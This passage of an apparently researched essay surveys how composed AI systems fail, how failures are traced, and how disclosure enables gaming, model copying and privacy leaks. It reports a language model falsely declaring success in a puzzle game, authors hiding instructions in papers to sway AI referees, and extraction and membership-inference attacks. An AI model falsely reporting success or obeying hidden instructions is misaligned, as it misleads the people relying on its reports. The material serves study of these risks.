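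Engineers sometimes build such dependencies on purpose. A lender with a good model for personal loans might want one for small businesses, and the quickest way is to train a second model that takes the first one's score and learns a small correction. Another team might then train a third model to correct the second one's score for start-ups. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade. It can end in deadlock, where engineers avoid improving any one model because doing so would make the whole system worse.

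In other cases the people responsible for a model don't know that a dependency exists. If the lender writes its credit scores to a log file, the marketing department might start using them to decide who gets a letter about mortgages. The credit team, unaware of this, would leave the letters out of any account of what its model does. Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access so that nobody can use a model's output without declaring it.

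A harder case is two systems that influence each other only through the outside world. One company's trading model moves share prices, and another company's model responds to them. The two companies share no code, data or contract, so neither could find the connection in its own records.

Sculley and colleagues also estimate that a mature system built around a general-purpose machine learning package might be at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest moving data in and out of the package. Someone who understood every neuron in the model would still have most of the system's code left to read, although programmers do know how to read ordinary code.

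### Improvements that make things worse

Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and did not measure how often these problems occur. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed in an experiment that improving a component can make a system worse, even after engineers retrain everything that depends on it.

The researchers used a system like one a self-driving car might have. One model compares images from two cameras to estimate how far away things are, and other models use its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the distance model with one that had a lower average error on its own test (1.21 instead of 1.28). They then retrained the detectors, but the average precision of one car detector still fell from 39.91 to 38.75, and a different type of car detector also got worse.

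The likely reason is that the new distance model was better at close range and worse at long range, where most cars are. The test for the distance model gave little weight to the errors that most affected the car detector.

The score of one pedestrian detector fell more, from 34.42 to 27.64, for a different reason. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new distance model was better, but the detector had also been trained on more distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues retrained the detector on nearby pedestrians only, switching to the new distance model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

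The drop was surprising, but the researchers could explain it in a few sentences once they had examined both models and the data passing between them. An engineer with full documentation of the distance model alone would have expected the car's perception to improve.

Wu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of a specification. An ordinary software component comes with a statement of what it must do, and a programmer can rewrite the component freely as long as it still does that. A trained model usually has only a test score, and two models with similar scores can make quite different mistakes.

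### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that auditors can't establish whether a system treats people fairly just by testing each component separately.

They use a definition called individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of a good result. For each task, someone specifies a distance D(u, v) between any two people u and v, and the difference between their chances may not exceed that distance. If two people are equally qualified for a job, their distance for that task is zero, so they must have equal chances of seeing an advertisement for it.

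Suppose two advertisers, one offering jobs and the other selling household goods, compete for the only advertising space on a website. When both bid for the same person, the household advertiser wins because it pays more. Suppose also that a new mother and a colleague without children are equally qualified for the job.

| | New mother | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the household advertiser bids | 80% | 20% |
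| Chance that the job advertiser bids | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of seeing the job advertisement | 10% | 40% |

Both advertisers are fair by the definition. The job advertiser treats the two women identically, and the household advertiser may treat them differently because the women's interest in its products differs. But the mother sees the job advertisement only when the household advertiser doesn't bid, so her chance of seeing it is 10% (20% × 50%), while her colleague's is 40% (80% × 50%).

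In general, if p is the chance that the winning advertiser bids for someone and p′ is the chance that the other one does, the person sees the second advertisement with probability (1 − p)p′. If two people have the same positive p′ but different values of p, their chances of seeing it must differ. In the example, settling ties by tossing a coin narrows the gap but still leaves the mother with a 30% chance and her colleague with 45%. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with meaningful distances, some pair of individually fair advertisers, though not necessarily every pair, will produce an unfair result whatever the tie-breaking rule.

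Components that are each fair can produce an unfair result together even when they don't compete. Suppose each of three lenders gives one applicant a 20% chance of a loan and another a 30% chance, and this gap of 10 percentage points reflects the real difference between them. If the lenders decide independently, the applicants' chances of getting at least one loan are 49% and 66%, a gap of 17 points.

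Correcting the result without understanding its cause can hide the problem. If the job advertiser notices that it reaches too few women, it may bid more for women in general. It will then reach more of the women whom the household advertiser doesn't value highly, but still be outbid for mothers. Equal numbers of men and women will see the job advertisement, but mothers will still miss it. The job advertiser may be unable to detect this because it may have no data on who is a parent, and in some places it could not legally collect any.

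Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately can't reliably show whether a system is fair. As a remedy, they propose choosing one advertiser at random before anyone bids and letting only that advertiser decide. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, each woman in the example has a 25% chance of seeing the job advertisement. However, the website shows fewer advertisements, and the mother's chance of seeing any falls from 90% to 65%.

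This is a strong argument against approving a system part by part, but a much weaker one against transparency, because anyone who knows both bidding rules and the tie-breaking rule can work out the unfairness with one multiplication. The outsider needs to know how the parts combine, and an operator can often publish that without revealing much about any of the parts.

### Finding the culprit in a team of AI agents

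Researchers have recently begun to measure how well failures can be traced through systems of many components. They mostly study teams of AI agents, in which several language models take roles such as planner, programmer and checker, and send each other messages in plain language. Because the messages are easy to read, failures in these systems should be relatively easy to explain.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six experts study seven popular frameworks for building teams of language-model agents. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross-purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. For example, an agent may withhold information that another needs, or ignore what another agent has told it. Experts who applied the categories separately agreed closely. The researchers then used a language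 model to label 1,642 logs with the same categories.

The same study also tested changes to a team of AI agents that writes software. Clearer instructions about each role raised the share of successful tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and reorganising the team raised it by 15.6. The underlying language model stayed the same, so even a complete explanation of that model could not have accounted for the difference.

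*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar failures among agents that estimate the probability of future events. In one chain of agents, the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another team, mutual criticism led the agents to drop a correct minority view. The paper suggests that engineers may be able to predict from a team's design alone which failures it is prone to. If so, a published diagram of the team would help outsiders predict them too.

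Finding the specific step that made a task fail is harder. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. For each failure, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The researchers then tested whether language models could find both when shown the whole log at once, when shown one step at a time, or by repeatedly halving the log to narrow down the location. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

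Those figures are now out of date. The table compares them with two studies from 2026.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, log of outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full log | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, full log and reruns | 67% | 33% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best results on short logs | 67% | 52% |
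| Zheng and colleagues, best results on long logs | 82% | 39% |

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on the Who&When failures. On logs averaging 9 steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step 52% of the time. On logs averaging 29 steps, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of cases, and the slightly older Opus 4.8 found the right step in 39%. Random guessing among 29 steps would be right about 3% of the time. All the percentages for long logs are multiples of one twenty-eighth, which suggests that the test set had only 28 failures, so small differences between models mean little.

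The same study suggests that a model's internal activations contain more information about where a failure occurred than its answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that reads information from these activations, to identify the failing step. For Qwen 7B, a small open model, the probe was right on 48% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were never right on more than 14%. Changing how information flowed inside the model raised the accuracy of its answers to 30%. Some of the apparent difficulty of tracing failures therefore comes from the tools used to trace them.

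*DCFA* (2026), which proposes tracing failures through a graph of which steps depend on which, notes that existing methods still get worse as logs get longer. Zhu (2026), in *StepFinder*, reports a lightweight method that finds the failing step in Who&When more accurately than methods based on language models, and in 79% less time than the fastest of them.

### What the log contains

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of these studies for a debate about transparency because it varies how much the investigator can see. The Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the cases, developers could not reliably identify the source of the failure from such a log.

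If an agent reports the population of the wrong city, a log that contains only its answer will make the agent seem at fault. A reader who can also see the agent's instructions may find that the planner named the wrong city and the agent followed its instructions.

Chen and colleagues collected 220 new failures from three systems and kept a full log of each, including every agent's instructions, inputs and tool use, and the system's design. With the full log, an AI investigator correctly identified the step that caused the failure 30% of the time. When the researchers removed the inputs and the information about the system, its accuracy fell to 17%. Letting the investigator rerun the system from a suspect step, to see whether a change would have prevented the failure, raised accuracy to 33%. In these tests the investigator knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer,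 which an outside auditor will often lack, its accuracy with the full log was 26%.

An accuracy of 30% is low for something as serious as assigning blame, but part of the shortfall may be because a failure can have more than one culprit. Suppose a research agent invents a fact at step 3 and a checker fails to catch it at step 5. Step 3 is decisive under the rule of Zhang and colleagues, since correcting it would have saved the task, but step 5 is decisive under the rule of Chen and colleagues, because the team could still have recovered until the checker failed. Two investigators with the same complete log could therefore name different steps, and both could be correct under the rules they used.

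People disagree about such cases too. When experts labelled the 220 failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that more than one step in a log can count as decisive, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have several labels because its causes may interact. A good explanation of the invented fact would mention both agents. Requiring a single agent to be named will sometimes produce a misleading answer, for the same reason that a ranking of income and rent misleads when the two rise and fall together.

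### The problem of many hands

When several organisations build the components, tracing a failure also means working out who owes the explanation. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed this in 1996 as the problem of many hands, in which it is hard to hold any one person responsible for a result that many people contributed to. It was one of four barriers to accountability that she thought computers had created. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to all four and argues that machine learning presents new difficulties for accountability.

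A lender might tell a refused applicant that a fraud rating counted against her. The vendor replies that it supplies the rating but doesn't decide who gets a loan. The rating rose because a data company recorded a change of address, and the data company points out that she did move. All three are telling the truth, but the applicant still doesn't know whether moving house should have led to the refusal, or whom to ask.

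In 2023 Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh described systems built from many components as algorithmic supply chains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises their point as being that responsibility for developing, deploying and operating a modular system falls on many actors, when it might once have fallen on one organisation.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may never reach the company that uses such a system.

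- A supplier knows about the risk but keeps it confidential, probably for commercial reasons.
- A supplier has created the risk without realising it.
- The risk comes from the interaction of several suppliers' products, and appears only when someone puts the whole system to use.

A regulator or a determined customer can demand information about a risk that a supplier keeps confidential. When a risk arises from the interaction between components, no supplier has the information to disclose, so somebody has to test the assembled system, and usually only the lender is in a position to do it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while still holding the company at the end of the chain accountable.

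An explanation can also lose accuracy as it passes along the chain. Suppose the data company's description of its records is right for 90% of people, the vendor's description of its filter for 90% of ratings, and the lender's description of its model for 90% of decisions. If the errors are independent, all three are right for only about 73% of applicants. With ten such descriptions, the figure would be about 35%. Real errors may overlap or cancel, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small inaccuracies could accumulate.

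Measurements of real supply chains are scarce. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* mentions work from 2025 that models the chains as networks and analyses how well upstream interventions can enforce downstream results, but it finds that researchers have done relatively little to document which organisations depend on which. Wu and colleagues left open whether making an upstream model fairer could make the models that depend on it less fair. Dwork and Ilvento's theorem gives a reason to think it could, since fairness in each part doesn't guarantee fairness in the whole, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

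### When dividing the work helps

There is a good case that modularity makes a system easier to explain, because an investigator can examine the components individually. The lender bought its fraud filter separately, so someone can read an applicant's fraud rating, compare it with other applicants' ratings and ask how a lower rating would have affected the decision. If a single large network took in the application and produced the decision, there would be no fraud rating to examine.

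In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a three-part system that writes captions for images. A detector lists words for what it finds in the image, a language model turns the words into 500 possible captions without seeing the image, and a ranker chooses one. Only 57.8% of the captions satisfied the people who rated them.

The researchers paid people online to correct the output of one part at a time, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. This showed how much the captions would improve if that part worked well.

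| Part corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had expected the detector to matter most, but the experiment showed that the ranker did. The full set of corrections for 1,000 images cost $1,850.

Corrections sometimes made the captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When people removed the computer from the list, the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and described a person instead. Wu and colleagues found the same kind of problem. On average, though, the parts interacted less than such examples suggest. The gains from correcting the three parts separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, and correcting everything together gained 29.1. For this system, describing each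 part separately came close to describing the whole, at least in terms of overall quality.

Nushi and colleagues state two conditions for their method. Each part must have clearly defined inputs and outputs, and people must be able to understand what passes between the parts. People can understand a list of words, but not a list of 4,000 unlabelled numbers, which is what one neural network often passes to another.

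The experiments with AI agents provide more direct evidence for the value of logging, since Chen and colleagues changed only what the investigator could see. But even with a full log, the investigator missed most of the decisive steps. Logs seem to be more useful for identifying the component responsible than the moment when things went wrong, and the component may be all that an applicant needs to know to decide whom to complain to.

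An operator can go further by specifying what each component must deliver. Wu and colleagues suggest calibrating a model's outputs so that the numbers have a fixed meaning. The lender's contract could require that about 40 of every 100 applications with a fraud rating of 40 are fraudulent. A vendor whose ratings were 10 too high would then be in breach, and someone would probably find the error before the credit model learned to correct for it. Calibration does not prevent every problem, because two calibrated filters can still make different mistakes about different people.

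Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen version of an input until engineers have checked its replacement. This would have prevented the sudden 10-point error, but the system would have used an older filter for a while, and engineers would have had to maintain two.

Record-keeping can also cover the people around the software. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes reviewability, a proposal by Cobbe and colleagues under which an organisation records suitable information at every stage, starting with the problem it wanted to solve and how the system would affect people. Unlike a log of individual decisions, such a record could show that the lender never tested the filter and the credit model together.

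Suppose the lender would have accepted an applicant in March but refuses her in April, after both the filter and the credit model have changed. If it saved the old versions, it can run her application through all four combinations of old and new. If the new filter with the old model also leads to a refusal, the change to the filter was enough to cause it. If only the new filter with the new model leads to a refusal, the interaction between the two changes caused it.

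Twenty components would give 1,048,576 combinations. The lender could replace one component at a time in 20 runs, and every pair in another 190. These runs would find most simple causes but could miss one that involved three or more components. If a vendor refuses to let the lender keep old versions of its filter, the lender can still store every rating it receives. The applicant could then see that her fraud rating rose from 30 to 45 between March and April, and she would at least know which company to ask.

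## Experiments on disclosing rules and explanations

When a lender tells a refused applicant that her fraud rating rose from 30 to 45, it also tells her what to work on. She might correct a mistake in her records, or make her application look less suspicious while remaining just as risky. Mathematical models of gaming rely on assumptions about how people respond to secret and published rules, but experiments can measure those responses.

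### An app that paid for phone habits

The best evidence comes from a field experiment in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) first reported the results, and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) revised the analysis. The researchers modelled the experiment on lending apps that score applicants by how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan of this kind at the time. Secrecy had not always protected the lenders. One fraudster studied a lender's approvals for several months, worked out the pattern and took $30,000 in a day.

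Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid small rewards instead. It ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 facts about each person's phone use, such as how many calls they made, which apps they opened and how full they kept the battery. Every Wednesday the app offered each participant a new challenge that lasted until the following Tuesday, and the researchers sent the money a day later.

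In some weeks, participants received the same reward whatever they did, so the researchers could observe their natural habits. In others, the app paid for a single habit chosen at random, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In the last eight weeks, the app predicted a characteristic of each participant and paid more the higher the prediction. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that the participant was a high earner. Other targets included intelligence, marital status and technical skill.

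For these last weeks, the researchers randomly decided which target each participant got, whether an ordinary or a manipulation-resistant rule set the payment, and whether the participant could see that rule. People with a secret rule knew only what the app was meant to predict and how much they could earn. People with a published rule saw the formula in plain words and had a calculator that showed how much different habits would earn them. Each rule used at most three habits, partly so that people could read it on a small screen. Nobody who had seen a published rule for a target later received a secret rule for it.

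### The cost of changing a habit

To design the manipulation-resistant rules, the researchers needed to know how hard each habit was to change. They assumed that the cost of a change grows with its square, so that sending 20 extra texts is four times as much trouble as sending ten. If the app pays β cents per text, and c measures how hard texting is to change, a person who sends Δ extra texts gains

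βΔ − ½cΔ²

This is largest when Δ = β/c. The researchers could estimate c because they had set β at random and the app recorded Δ. For outgoing texts, c was about 0.035, so a reward of one cent per text would lead to about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls, c was about 0.48, so the same reward would lead to only two extra calls. Responses were roughly proportional to the rewards, as they should be under the formula, although people reacted less to penalties.

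People also differed in how easily they could change their habits. Those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as those at the 10th. These differences matter more than the average change. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the app could subtract 29 and lose no accuracy. But if one person sent 40 extra texts and another sent 20, the extra texts would create a gap between them that has nothing to do with their incomes.

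An ordinary rule uses the weights that best fit people's natural habits. For one habit x with weight β, a target y and a constant α, it minimises the average of (y − α − βx)². The manipulation-resistant rule minimises the average of (y − α − β(x + β/c))², where c is larger for people who find the habit harder to change. It therefore fits the habits that people are likely to have once they know the weights. For income, the ordinary rule deducted 0.4 cents for each outgoing text, while the resistant rule deducted 0.1 cents. The resistant rule also ignored incoming texts and used evening texts, which were harder to change.

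### Secret and published rules compared

Each participant's correct payment depended on their true characteristics. For example, someone whose income was at or above the 90th percentile should have received the full $10. The table shows the typical gap between the payment a rule gave and the correct one across all targets, measured as root-mean-square error, which counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones.

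| Rule | Error when secret | Error when published |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-resistant | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. If an operator had switched to the resistant rule when publishing, its error would have been only 9.3% higher than with the secret ordinary rule. The resistant rule's error was about 11% higher when published than when kept secret.

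These estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals from roughly 11% to 35% for the ordinary rule and from 1% to 18% for the switch to the resistant one. They also changed between versions of the paper, from 23% and about 8% in 2020 to 17% and 6% in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), by the same researchers.

When participants could see the rule, about 75% of the estimated changes in their habits went in the direction that paid, compared with 39% when the rule was secret. Guessing by participants who couldn't see the rule did little harm to its accuracy. The ordinary rule's error was $3.78 when it was secret and $3.66 on data from weeks when nobody had a reason to change their habits. Akyol and colleagues' assumption that people don't game a secret rule was therefore nearly right in this experiment.

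An operator could use the same method to estimate, before publishing a rule, how much disclosure would increase its error. Using only data from the earlier weeks, the researchers' model predicted that publishing resistant rules would raise the error by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% they later observed. The model greatly overestimated the increase for ordinary rules, predicting that their error would more than double. Asking people to predict the response is cheaper but less reliable. When 171 survey respondents predicted how Kenyans would react to rewards, the difficulty of changing behavior implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty.

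### Small stakes and short challenges

Increases in error of 9% and 23% are large for some of these rules, which had very little accuracy to lose. The habits in the researchers' main analysis explained less than 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence scores. A rule that explains 3% of the variation has an error only about 1.5% lower than paying everyone the average, so even a small increase would make it useless. Other targets, such as how many texts someone had sent in their first week, were presumably easier to predict. A lender with good repayment records has more accuracy to lose, and the Kenyan percentages don't show how much of it the lender would keep after publishing its rule.

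The choice of targets probably makes publication look worse than it usually would be. The researchers favoured targets for which the ordinary and resistant rules differed substantially, which they acknowledge tends to select rules that are sensitive to manipulation.

The small stakes have the opposite effect. The average payment was between $3 and $4 a week, not far below the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya, but under some rules participants could do little to increase it. Ten extra calls in a week earned about six cents under the ordinary income rule. Cofone and Strandburg count gaming as a serious threat only if it is worthwhile, and here it hardly was. People might work much harder to game a rule that decided whether they got a mortgage.

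Some theorists argue that publishing a rule can make decisions more accurate. The main results from Kenya do not support this, but the experiment ruled out two of the main ways it could happen. Sending fewer texts doesn't raise anyone's income, so participants could not respond by acquiring the trait the rule was meant to detect, as workers do when they take degrees in the model by Wang and colleagues. Payments also rose smoothly with the score, so there was no cut-off for participants to aim for and narrowly miss. Such near misses cause much of the harm that Ghalme and colleagues attribute to secrecy.

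Gaming can also improve accuracy if the people best at it are the ones the operator wants to select. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate a case in which even an ordinary rule becomes more accurate once people respond to it.

The appendix also contains a result that seems to favour publication. Among participants who had never been paid in earlier weeks for the habits in the rule they later faced, the error was $5.12 when the ordinary rule was secret and $4.68 when it was published. For the resistant rule, the figures were $4.41 and $4.11. Both differences are about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced them. The $5.12 is also hard to interpret, because this group supplied 86% of the observations with secret rules, and a simple average over the same people could not be that far above the full sample's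 $3.78. A few small subgroups probably had a large influence on the figure.

Each challenge lasted less than a week, and the operator never responded to the gaming. Over a year, loan applicants would share what they had learned and the lender would retrain its model. Björkegren and colleagues used their cost estimates to simulate an operator that repeatedly retrains an ordinary rule. After about four rounds, the retrained rule did nearly as well as the resistant rule, then got worse. For the intelligence target, it eventually did worse than before any retraining.

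Retraining can repeatedly undo its own changes because each new rule responds to the gaming of the last one. When people game a habit, the next rule gives it less weight. They then stop gaming it, so it looks informative again and the following rule restores its weight. A lender that relies on monthly retraining to counter gaming could face this cycle, although real applicants may adjust more slowly than simulated ones.

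### Language models as players, advisers and judges

Disclosing a criterion can also change how a program behaves. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model playing a puzzle game that it could complete only by matching a particular site with the right token. In some games, one extra sentence stated this requirement and added that stopping and declaring success would not count. Without the sentence, the model gave a false verdict in 18 of 59 games and attempted a match in 4. With it, the model gave no false verdicts in 58 games and attempted a match in 42.

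The extra sentence stating the criterion made the model more honest, but the model won none of the games in which it had that sentence. Because the sentence described the real goal instead of a proxy, the model could not meet the criterion without achieving the goal. The experiment used one system and six puzzles, so the size of the effect may differ for other models or tasks.

People who know a rule still have to work out how best to respond to it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) describes a user study in which participants saw a chart of a rule's true weights and divided ten hours among two or four features. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature raised it by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5 points, and each further hour by 1 point.

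Suppose someone has ten hours to divide between two features with weights of 70% and 30%. The best plan is to spend eight hours on the first and two on the second, which raises the overall score by 24 points. Dividing the time equally raises it by 22.5 points, and spending all ten hours on the first feature raises it by 22.4. In a task like this, people can misjudge a published rule quite badly and still get most of the benefit.

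Applicants can now also ask a chatbot for help. In each of five settings, *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) simulates 1,000 people who ask a language model how to divide their effort under a published rule. The Kenyan participants, who took part in 2019 and early 2020, had a calculator but no chatbot. People today might therefore exploit a complicated rule more fully than the Kenyan participants did.

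Björkegren and colleagues note that companies already spend many millions of dollars a year to raise their websites in search results. Writers have a similar incentive to tailor their texts to a language model that ranks or judges them.

*Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* is a theoretical study of a version of this problem in peer review, where authors can hide instructions in a paper to influence an AI referee. It finds that manipulation can sometimes help. If the AI's reviews are poor and the chance of detection is moderate, only authors with weak papers take the risk. A detected attempt is then a sign of a weak paper, and human referees have a reason to read some papers themselves instead of leaving them all to the AI. As in the simulation in the Kenyan appendix, gaming is informative because some kinds of people do it more than others.

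### Copying a model from its explanations

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed that some explanations quickly reveal the model itself, so a lender that gives them to applicants may not be able to keep its model secret. They studied gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. For a scorecard whose four items are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, the gradient is 4, 3, 2 and 1, so a single explanation reveals every weight, and only the cut-off remains secret.

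A neural network takes longer to copy. Milli and colleagues analysed networks with one layer of hidden units, each of which outputs zero until the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, after which its output rises linearly. The gradient is constant until a change in the input pushes a unit past its threshold. The gradient then jumps, and the jump reveals that unit's weights up to a scaling factor.

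The method needs a number of gradients proportional to h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, regardless of the number of inputs. Someone who sees only the network's decisions needs at least on the order of d × h decisions, where d is the number of inputs. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 100 hidden units and 1,000 inputs would require several hundred gradients or at least 100,000 decisions.

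Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of what explanations reveal, including an experiment by Milli and colleagues on recognising handwritten digits. Building a copy of the model with 95% accuracy took ten gradients, compared with 1,000 queries using only the model's answers. A gradient has a number for every pixel, so it contains far more information than an answer such as "7".

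Other explanations reveal less, but they can still help someone copy a model. When a lender tells an applicant what would have changed its decision, it reveals a point close to its cut-off. In one study of census data, 1,000 queries with such advice produced a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time, provided the copier knew how common each value of each feature was. Copying an image classifier without any of its training data took far more queries. With gradients, it took 2.5 million to reach 81% accuracy, compared with 20 million for an earlier method.

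A refused applicant normally gets one letter explaining the decision, and a lender would notice someone who asked for a million. But applicants could pool their letters to copy the lender's model. Withholding explanations would not fully protect the model from copying, because people can construct their own explanations from its answers. Adding noise to the explanations may not help much either. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, simple changes to the explanations altered the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

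A copy of the model is a serious problem for an operator that relies on secrecy to prevent gaming, because applicants can test changes on it as often as they like. It is much less of a problem if the operator designed its rule to work even when applicants know it, although the operator may still not want competitors to have its model.

### Revealing people's data

Explanations can also expose the people whose records trained a model. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) concerns this risk, which includes membership inference, or working out whether a person's record was in the training data. Finding someone's record in the training data of a lender's model would reveal that they had borrowed from the lender.

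Membership inference is possible because models often fit the records they were trained on more closely than new ones. The output may then change less in response to small changes in those records, so an unusually small gradient can suggest that a record was in the training data. Advice to refused applicants can provide a similar clue, because the size of the recommended change shows how far the applicant is from the model's cut-off.

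An explanation can also reveal private facts about the person who receives it. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses their own queries to learn how feature attributions vary with the inputs, then infers another person's private data from that person's attribution report. A letter stating exactly how much each fact counted could therefore reveal an applicant's income to anyone who saw it, even if it never stated the income. Limiting the number of queries offers little protection once someone else has the letter.

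The risk added by explanations is harder to measure, since a model's answers alone can reveal some of the same information. A fair test would compare the same attacker with and without the explanations, but many of the studies also changed other parts of the attack. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and that no defence always works. The risk depends heavily on how detailed the explanation is. A letter that names the four main reasons for a refusal reveals much less than a full list of attributions.

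## Scoring and matching rules that became public

Participants in the Kenyan experiment could earn only a few dollars and had less than a week to change their habits. Health insurance and places at good schools are worth much more, and governments allocate them under rules that stay the same for years. The records of such systems show how people respond when a lot is at stake. But nobody chose at random which rules to publish, so it is harder to tell whether disclosure caused what followed.

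### Colombia's poverty score

In 1994 Colombia began a "Census of the Poor" to decide who should get subsidised health insurance. Municipal staff interviewed families door to door, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods, and entered the answers into a program supplied by the central government. The program calculated a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on utilities, housing, education and household make-up. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified.

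Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that, starting in 1998, the number of people at each score dropped sharply just above the cut-off. This drop grew until 2003. Before 1998, any difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Living conditions vary gradually across millions of people, so about as many families should score 48 as 47. Suppose 1,000 families belong at each score from 43 to 52, and officials take five points off the scores of 300 families at each score from 48 to 52. The records will then show 1,300 families at each score from 43 to 47 and only 700 at each score from 48 to 52. Gradual differences in poverty would not explain such an abrupt drop exactly at the government's cut-off.

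In an earlier version of the paper, Camacho and Conover (2010) ruled out several innocent explanations. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and the scores they produce show no jump at 47. Scores calculated from household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain from their answers, show no jump there either. The mix of richer and poorer neighbourhoods that officials visited also stayed roughly constant.

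The records also contained cruder signs of cheating. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of other families interviewed in the same place and month. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with about half in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31.

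Camacho and Conover estimate that officials and others changed the scores of roughly three million people between 1994 and 2003, in a country of about 40 million. The changes cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of the people whose scores fell may have been in need, in which case the cheating corrected a fault in the formula.

To lower its score honestly, a family would have to move to a worse house or lose years of schooling, but an official could lower it by typing different answers. Whether a feature is easy to change, one of the four conditions for harmful gaming, therefore depends on who enters the data. Cofone and Strandburg argued that disclosure does little to help people who lie on forms, because they can lie without knowing the formula. The Colombian case is evidence against this, since an official who knows the formula can find one set of answers that qualifies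 and use it repeatedly.

Officials had a political motive. The drop at the cut-off was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before the next election. It was slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers.

The government had given the formula to the people who could alter the records, but had not published it. Publication might even have helped to catch any who did, since Camacho and Conover used the formula to recalculate scores and check them against the recorded ones.

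Politics had influenced the system even before officials learned the secret formula. Many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and local politicians held more interviews around elections. Colombia started a second census in 2003 with a new secret formula, but Camacho and Conover cite a study that found people manipulating that one too.

These officials were also careless. If they had invented varied answers and spread the false scores between 20 and 40, there would have been no block of identical families, and the drop just above 47 would have been smaller. Researchers are more likely to discover clumsy gaming than the skilful kind, so a system with clean records may still have been gamed.

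### Links as votes

In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published PageRank, the method that made their search engine successful. It treats a link from one web page to another as a vote, and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves. In the published formula, a page's score is

0.15 + 0.85 × (the sum, over all pages that link to it, of each page's score divided by its number of links)

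The average score is about 1, and a page with no incoming links scores 0.15. If a shop owner creates 1,000 such pages, each with a single link to the shop, the shop's score becomes 0.15 + 0.85 × 1,000 × 0.15, or about 128, even though nobody else's page links to it.

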